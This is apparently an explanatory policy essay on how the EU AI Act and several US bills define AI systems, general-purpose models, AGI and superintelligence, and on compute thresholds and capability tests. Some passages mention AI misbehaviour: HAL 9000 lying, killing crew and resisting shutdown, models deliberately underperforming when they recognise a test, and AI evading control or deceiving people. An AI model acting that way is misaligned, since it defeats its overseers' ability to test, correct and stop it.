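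The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But a mistake about whether software counts as an AI system usually matters little, because the Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The requirements depend mostly on what people use a system for. The Act bans a few uses, such as harmful manipulation, and sets strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing among job applicants.

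### What counts as a general-purpose model

A language model has no single use, so the Act has a separate category for it, the "general-purpose AI model", which "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition resembles those of AGI, but it includes no comparison with people and no required level of skill beyond "competently". DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that critics had called the definition vague.

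In July 2025 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* to make the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model easier to apply. According to the guidelines, officials could not list every ability such a model must have, so they chose an indicator that developers can check. A model probably qualifies if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls this training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability.

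The threshold of 10²³ operations is roughly the computation that developers typically use to train a model with one billion adjustable values on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per value for each fragment of text, so 10²³ operations would train a model of that size on about 17 trillion fragments. The Commission first proposed 10²², according to a comparison of the draft and final texts in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Officials raised the figure because the smaller models among their examples came from academic and nonprofit research, which they didn't think was representative of what the Act should cover.

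Language gets special treatment because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. This is close to Agüera y Arcas's explanation of how text predictors became general. But the indicator isn't decisive. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it has the necessary breadth.

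Stricter rules apply to models that may pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities", which it uses to classify these models, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the leading models improve, and it doesn't identify any level of capability as AGI.

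### The Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards for companies to follow weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The general starting date had been August 2, 2026. Legislators also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but limited the ban for providers that take adequate precautions. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which contains the amended text, shows no change to the definitions of an AI system or a general-purpose model.

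Other parts of the Act are now in effect. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement had begun on August 2, including against developers of general-purpose models, who can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Chatbots must also tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

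### Four machines under the Act

The definitions give some surprising results when applied to machines of very different ability.

| Machine | AI system? | General-purpose model inside? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labeled email | Yes | No | Almost no duties |
| Chess program with hand-written scoring | No | No | Outside the Act |
| Mona, the café manager in Stockholm | Yes | Yes, Google's Gemini | Must disclose that it is an AI, with further duties for some tasks |
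| HAL 9000 | Yes | Probably | Depends on its tasks and its model |

The Commission gives the spam filter as an example of an AI system because it learns to recognize spam from emails that people have labeled. A filter that follows a rule written by a person, such as deleting every message that contains the word "lottery", would not be an AI system.

How well a chess program plays doesn't affect how the AI Act classifies it. Even Deep Blue would probably be outside the Act, because it relied mainly on search and on scoring rules that people had designed. A program that learned by playing against itself would be an AI system, but if it could only play chess, it wouldn't contain a general-purpose model, however much computing its training took.

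The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model leads to two sets of duties. In Mona's case, Google is responsible for Gemini, and Andon Labs for the agent that runs the café. The duties also depend on what Mona does. Screening and ranking applicants for a barista's job would make it a high-risk system, while ordering 3,000 rubber gloves doesn't. From December 2027, using Mona to screen applicants would require risk management, records and human oversight.

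HAL easily meets the definition of an AI system. The Commission counts "implicit" objectives, which people can only deduce from how a system behaves, so HAL's makers could not avoid the Act by showing that nobody told it to kill the crew. HAL's control of the doors and air may not make it high-risk, because the Act's lists include power supplies, road traffic, lifts and medical devices, but apparently not spacecraft.

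HAL's psychology reports might matter more. The Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from physical signs such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The safety exception would probably cover HAL, but emotion recognition is also on the high-risk list. Humans must be able to stop a high-risk system, so HAL's emotion recognition might require its makers to give Bowman an off switch.

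HAL's developer could have further duties because of the model underlying HAL. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which explains the purpose of the rules on systemic risk, mentions a model's capacity to control physical systems and problems with keeping a model under control and in line with human intent. The developer would have to consider both if HAL's model were classified as having systemic risk.

Nannini and colleagues reserve the phrase "the domain of science fiction" for a system that can change its own goals or intended field of use without outside control. In Clarke's novel, HAL kills to satisfy the orders people gave it, so it doesn't clearly fit this description and needs no special legal category.

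### What Europe gained and what critics say is missing

The main advantage of the Act's approach is that nobody has to decide whether a system is AGI. OpenAI's duties in Europe did not change when Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived. The EU can also require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities without knowing whether the model understands what it says. The Act covered agents without an amendment, which Nannini and colleagues attribute to a deliberate choice to define AI by what it does instead of by its design.

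The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, as it became clear that one model could be behind thousands of products. Covering this broad class of models fills a gap in a law organized around uses, because a developer may not know what customers will do with its model.

Critics think agents are still a weak point. Nannini and colleagues quote a report by the nonprofit The Future Society, which concluded that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". In April 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents "mainly" through its rules for general-purpose systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission calls its own views on agents "only preliminary".

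One difficulty is that a company assesses a high-risk system before releasing it, but an agent's behavior can change afterward as it saves notes and tries new tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace those changes. The Act covers such an agent, but its developer may have no lawful way to sell it once the high-risk rules start.

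The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not apply to Colossus or Skynet, two of the fictional machines people most often mention when they call for regulation.

The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This protects ordinary experiments, and developers of the most advanced models must still assess risks before a planned release. But a model that a company keeps for its own research and never sells might fall outside the rules, even if it were more capable than anything on sale, like the unreleased OpenAI model that found the Navier–Stokes proof before Astra translated it.

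## American bills on AGI and superintelligence

The EU left AGI out of its law, but American legislators have used both "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" in legislation. A defense law from December 2025 directs the Pentagon to plan for artificial general intelligence. A Senate bill from the same autumn defines superintelligence but does not base its rules on that term. A bill introduced in September 2026 would make building a superintelligence a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A loose definition does much more harm in a criminal law than in a planning document.

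### The Pentagon's committee

Section 1535 of Congress's annual defense authorization act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and assess the efforts of America's adversaries to develop it. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

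S. 2604, a July 2025 bill to create a very similar committee, defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill also distinguished AGI from narrow AI. It would have named the committee the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The enacted version dropped both the name and the definition.

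The lack of a definition probably matters little to the planning. The committee can prepare for an AI that equals a typical office worker and for one that outperforms every scientist without deciding which counts as AGI. A strict definition might even lead officials to neglect a dangerous system that fell just short of it. But the committee has to report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and if it writes that China is five years from AGI, readers will need to know what the committee means by the term.

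In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) worry more about how much effort the committee will make. Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. As of June 30, no public document showed whether the committee existed. Basumallik and colleagues do criticize undefined terms in a neighboring section, which requires the Pentagon to create "governance structures" for AI models. They understand why Congress left the standards to officials, since standards written into law can quickly become outdated. But when nobody knows what a term requires, Congress can't easily tell whether officials have complied.

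### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an AI is a superintelligence if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them. In outline, it can:

1. work well on its own for "long stretches of time", in settings without fixed limits and toward broad goals
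2. match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behavior
3. potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The first characteristic is autonomy, and the second combines breadth with a human level of performance. A machine that only matched people could therefore be a superintelligence under this bill. As Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) points out, the word generally refers to AI that surpasses even AGI. (President Trump uses it more loosely still. He said in September that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake.)

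Courts would find this definition hard to apply. It doesn't say how long a "long stretch" is, and the third characteristic contains both "potentially" and "plausibly", so a remote possibility might satisfy it. However, nobody could break the law by misjudging whether a system meets the definition, because the bill's duties don't depend on it. They apply to anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. They could not release the system unless they complied, and the fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

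The department would consider superintelligence only when reporting to Congress. It would estimate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalization. Officials would use the definition to decide what to look for, and training compute to decide whose systems to examine. This division is sensible because officials can investigate a vague possibility without fining anyone for it.

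The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" more broadly than it needs to, including any AI system that behaves contrary to instructions from its designers or operators. A chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator has set a limit of 100 would meet the definition, as would one that disables its off switch. Officials who took the definition literally would have far too many incidents to study.

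The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no action after the bill's referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. A later proposal from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office includes an Energy Department program with the same name.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He and his co-sponsor Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill about three weeks later. It is numbered S. 5493 in the Senate.

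The definition seems to have become narrower in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Suppose a model equals skilled people at 40 out of 100 kinds of work and does worse at the rest. The first version could ban it, because 40 kinds of work is a broad range. The second would not, because the model doesn't beat people at anything, and 40 is less than half.

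Both versions also ban any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the introduced version also covers humanity's destruction. This criterion doesn't require comparing machines with people, but nobody can test it directly. Officials would have to rely on smaller tests, such as whether a model can break into a simulated power grid.

The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Using such a system only inside a company would count as deployment. According to the text quoted by Del Schlangen in Reason in November, the term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include a system's capacity to deceive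 humans, to modify its own functions, and to give "uplift" (a significant advantage) to someone designing a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

Separately, the bill would pause work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling such systems would then need a charter from the department, which would review the company's plans before development and approve the finished system before release. A person who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to both intentional violations and reckless ones, in which a person knows of a substantial risk and ignores it.

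### Three machines under the three texts

Whether a definition covers a chess engine, GPT-6 Astra or HAL depends heavily on its wording. The chess engine here is a program such as Stockfish, which plays chess far better than any human but can do nothing else.

| Test | Chess engine | GPT-6 Astra | HAL 9000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535: AGI, undefined | No, in any common sense | Depends on the definition | Yes, in nearly any sense |
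| S. 2938: superintelligence | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| S. 2938: duties above 10²⁶ operations | No | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| Sanders–Casar summary: matches people across a broad range | No | Plausibly | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill: beats people in most domains or tasks | No | Nobody has measured it | Arguable |
| Sanders–Casar bill: precursor traits | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

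The chess engine doesn't meet any of the definitions because it lacks breadth. But the duties in S. 2938 depend only on the amount of computing used, so a company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a chess program would have to offer it to the Department of Energy for testing.

Astra would almost certainly have those duties. If each of its 100,000 training chips did a plausible 10¹⁵ or so useful operations a second, together they would pass 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. It is more doubtful that Astra is a superintelligence under S. 2938. The bill requires a system to work effectively on its own for long stretches, and Astra's successor ran five businesses for 77 hours without selling anything.

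HAL runs the ship for months, and its conversation and chess are at least as good as the crew's, so it has the first two characteristics in S. 2938. But it doesn't rewrite any of its own functions, even when it lies to the astronauts, kills four of them and resists being switched off. It may therefore not be a superintelligence under that bill, unless someone could easily give it that ability. The Sanders–Casar list would cover HAL because HAL deceives people.

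Much weaker programs could also have this trait. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, bluffed well enough to beat professional players. If a court read the capacity to deceive humans literally, Pluribus would count as a precursor to superintelligence. A judge would probably look for a narrower meaning, but a developer would have to predict which one.

### Does the ban cover AI already in use?

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. He cites the sponsors' statement, when they introduced the bill, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors. He also cites an estimate by METR, published on November 5, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration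 was due to the use of AI in research. People could argue about whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but Schlangen points out that the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, without requiring that they do so "greatly".

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A hospital could keep using a small model that reads X-rays. But his assurance does not address the general-purpose models that more than a billion people use, which are the most likely to have a listed trait.

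Today's AI abilities are the reason for the bill. The sponsors listed them as evidence of danger, so they should expect the ban to reach systems that have them. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said that companies in other industries don't get to set the rules according to their own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

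That is a coherent case for stopping, and anyone who thinks the risk is large enough will not mind losing some existing products. But it supports a much broader law than the bill's title suggests. A voter who supports a ban on superintelligence may not realize that the bill could also ban the assistant on her phone. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary.

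Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Schlangen notes that it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

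### What criminal law requires

Courts can strike down a criminal law under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if prosecutors can apply it however they like. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then decide how much risk was too much, and they had never managed to do this consistently. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has the same two problems, because a judge would have to imagine how an existing system might develop and then decide how likely superintelligence had to be for the law to apply.

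The six listed traits are more specific, so a court might strike down the general phrase but keep the list. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can ask lawyers and regulators for advice, and in laws that punish only people who knew what they were doing. A requirement of recklessness protects developers less, because if a developer's own tests are inconclusive, a prosecutor could argue that she knew of the risk and ignored it.

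Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Engineers can tell from a design whether a device is a nuclear weapon, and nobody builds one by accident. AI developers have much less warning. They can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add computing power, but not which new abilities will come with the improvement. If a company trains a model to fix bugs and finds a week later that it can also run most of an AI research project, the company already possesses a banned system under the Sanders–Casar bill. A law that gave the company a few days to report the discovery and secure the model would be much easier to obey, and would give it less reason to avoid testing for such abilities.

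Even after training, what a model can do depends on the software around it. Astra, for example, did far better at unfamiliar games when different software kept track of its reasoning. The clause about systems that someone could "easily" modify is meant to cover such cases, but a developer could dispute at length what counts as easy.

Measurement would also be difficult at trial. To prove that a system beats human performance in most domains or tasks, a prosecutor would have to specify which humans and count the tasks. The defense could choose the ten abilities in the 2025 definition of AGI, under which a model that keeps no memories from one day to the next has a glaring weakness. The prosecution could count mathematics, programming, translation, medicine, law and chess as separate domains, and show that the system beats humans in most of them. Both lists are reasonable, so it would be unfair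 for a prison sentence to depend on the choice between them.

Exact criteria have the opposite weakness, since they can exclude the systems that matter most. The section that Basumallik and colleagues criticize requires the Pentagon to assess every "major" AI system, but a system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The rule also excludes systems used solely for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the most powerful systems might have only a few users.

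### Training compute as a substitute

Legislators who want a clear threshold usually base it on training compute. A developer can calculate its training compute before training starts, and this measure doesn't depend on anyone's theory of intelligence. It is the only trigger in the Sanders–Casar bill that a company can be sure about in advance.

California and New York both use it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Most of New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that made it similar to SB 53.

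| Text | Training compute | Other conditions | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ operations or more | None | A pause, then a federal charter |
| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ | None | Federal testing before release |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ | A general model; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
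| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10²⁶ | Much the same as California | Similar duties, with incidents reported within 72 hours |

By the rule of thumb that links the EU's threshold to a model's size, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with a trillion adjustable values on about 17 trillion fragments of text, while 10²⁵ would train a model with only a tenth as many values on the same amount of text. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which scored 27 percent on the 2025 definition of AGI, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Sanders–Casar pause would therefore apply to a new model trained with that much computation, even if its abilities were ordinary.

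Compute is a poor guide to ability because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a level of performance that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take the following number after t months:

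C(t) = 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, the same performance would need only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. After seven years, the planned length of the testing program in S. 2938, it would need about 7 × 10²², which is below the level at which the EU presumes that a model is general-purpose. The estimate is rough and the trend may not last, but a fixed threshold would be badly out of date long before the seven years ended.

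Some improvements don't show up in training compute. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, Astra did much better at the unfamiliar games when it reasoned more, with no change to its training. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. New York's legislature tried to cover this in its original bill, which included some models that cost more than $5 million to distill from larger ones.

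One remedy is to let someone revise the number. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but the definition takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, which is about as hard as passing another law. The bill also calls for the secretary to recommend strategies that account for better algorithms. California requires a state department to recommend updates to the state's definitions each year, but legislators have to adopt them.

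People who want a worldwide ban face the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence much more strictly than the American bills do, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", and proposes preventing it partly by limiting the scale of training. According to the paper, the proposal would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but new development methods could make it less effective.

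A compute threshold still works well for deciding which companies must answer questions. If it wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer has to fill in some forms, but the mistake is far more serious when the consequence is an indefinite pause. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024 partly because focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold but mostly requires disclosure.

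### Dangerous abilities and thresholds of harm

Legislators could instead name the abilities they fear and have models tested for them. For example, to find out whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, testers can ask two groups of novices to plan a similar but harmless laboratory procedure, with one group using the model and the other using only a search engine. If the group with the model does much better, the model gives real help. Nobody has to decide whether the model is AGI, and a small model that passes 10²² operations is as easy to test as a large one.

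Such tests have their own problems. A thief and a bank can both use the ability to find flaws in the bank's software, so banning that ability also takes it away from defenders. A model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly, or because it recognized the test and deliberately did worse. Legislators also have to know which abilities to list. A list written in 2019 might have included writing fake news articles but would probably have missed agents that break into computers.

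Harm is easier to recognize than ability, because deaths and dollars mean the same thing to judges, engineers and insurers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also lists ways a model could contribute to such harm, including helping with biological or nuclear weapons and evading its developer's control, so its definition covers abilities as well as harm.

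Deaths can be counted only after a disaster, so a law meant to prevent one has to refer to the risk of harm, which must be estimated. California reduces this difficulty by requiring large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, rather than punishing every company whose model turns out to carry such a risk. New York's original bill would have gone further by forbidding the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators dropped that prohibition in the version they agreed on with the governor.

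### Leaving the decision to a regulator

Congress could also create an agency and let it decide. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) proposed a safety review office in the Commerce Department. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, opens with a title on governing frontier AI.

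In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ mainly in what developers must do before the regulator intervenes.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. This gives officials flexibility, but a developer may not know what will get a model blocked until it happens. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as the government does for new drugs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended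 actions against other people, so it combines official discretion with a rule based on harm. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents that no official has thought of, but it works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

None of the three is law. Unlike a fixed definition, they would let a regulator respond to a new kind of model without waiting for Congress. But the public would have to trust the regulator's judgment, and companies would try to influence it. Building an agency also takes time. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would start only after 18 months, by which time the leading models would probably be several generations newer.

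AI companies have proposed definitions too. In a July 2025 framework for a transparency law, Anthropic suggested setting thresholds by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Its example of a revenue threshold was about $100 million, which would exempt startups and university laboratories. But a well-funded company with no sales yet could train a very capable model and stay below it, so Anthropic suggested annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion as an alternative.

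### Can vague terms work?

Many lawyers would call this demand for precision excessive, since American law already depends on terms nobody can define exactly. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to enter an agreement "in restraint of trade", although nearly every contract restrains trade a little. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), executives of a turpentine company argued that this was too vague for a criminal law. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. Over the following decades, judges sorted business practices into types. Companies now know that agreeing on prices with a competitor is illegal, while the legality of most other agreements depends on their effects.

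"Superintelligence" could develop in the same way. A regulator might start by announcing that a model with certain test results is safely below the line, and each decision would make the next one easier to predict. The European Commission did something like this when it added a number that developers can check to the EU's vague definition of a general-purpose model. On this view, a precise definition adopted now would be worse because it would lock the mistakes of 2026 into law.

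The comparison with antitrust suggests that courts can eventually give a vague term a workable meaning, but they needed decades to refine "restraint of trade", and a leading AI model is out of date within months. Meanwhile, the first people prosecuted would learn what the term meant only through their own cases. Agencies also have less freedom to interpret ambiguous laws since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), because courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence would be wise to include such a provision.

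A permit requirement avoids much of the fair notice problem. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, a regulator might have to apply a vague standard to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but a developer can easily tell whether it has approval. The Sanders–Casar bill already includes such a requirement in its charters and approvals. If Congress reserved prison for people who knowingly trained or released a model without permission, or who defied an order to stop, nobody would have to guess whether a jury would consider the model superintelligent. Someone would still have to decide which models need a permit, but a compute threshold would probably be good enough for that if it were revised often.
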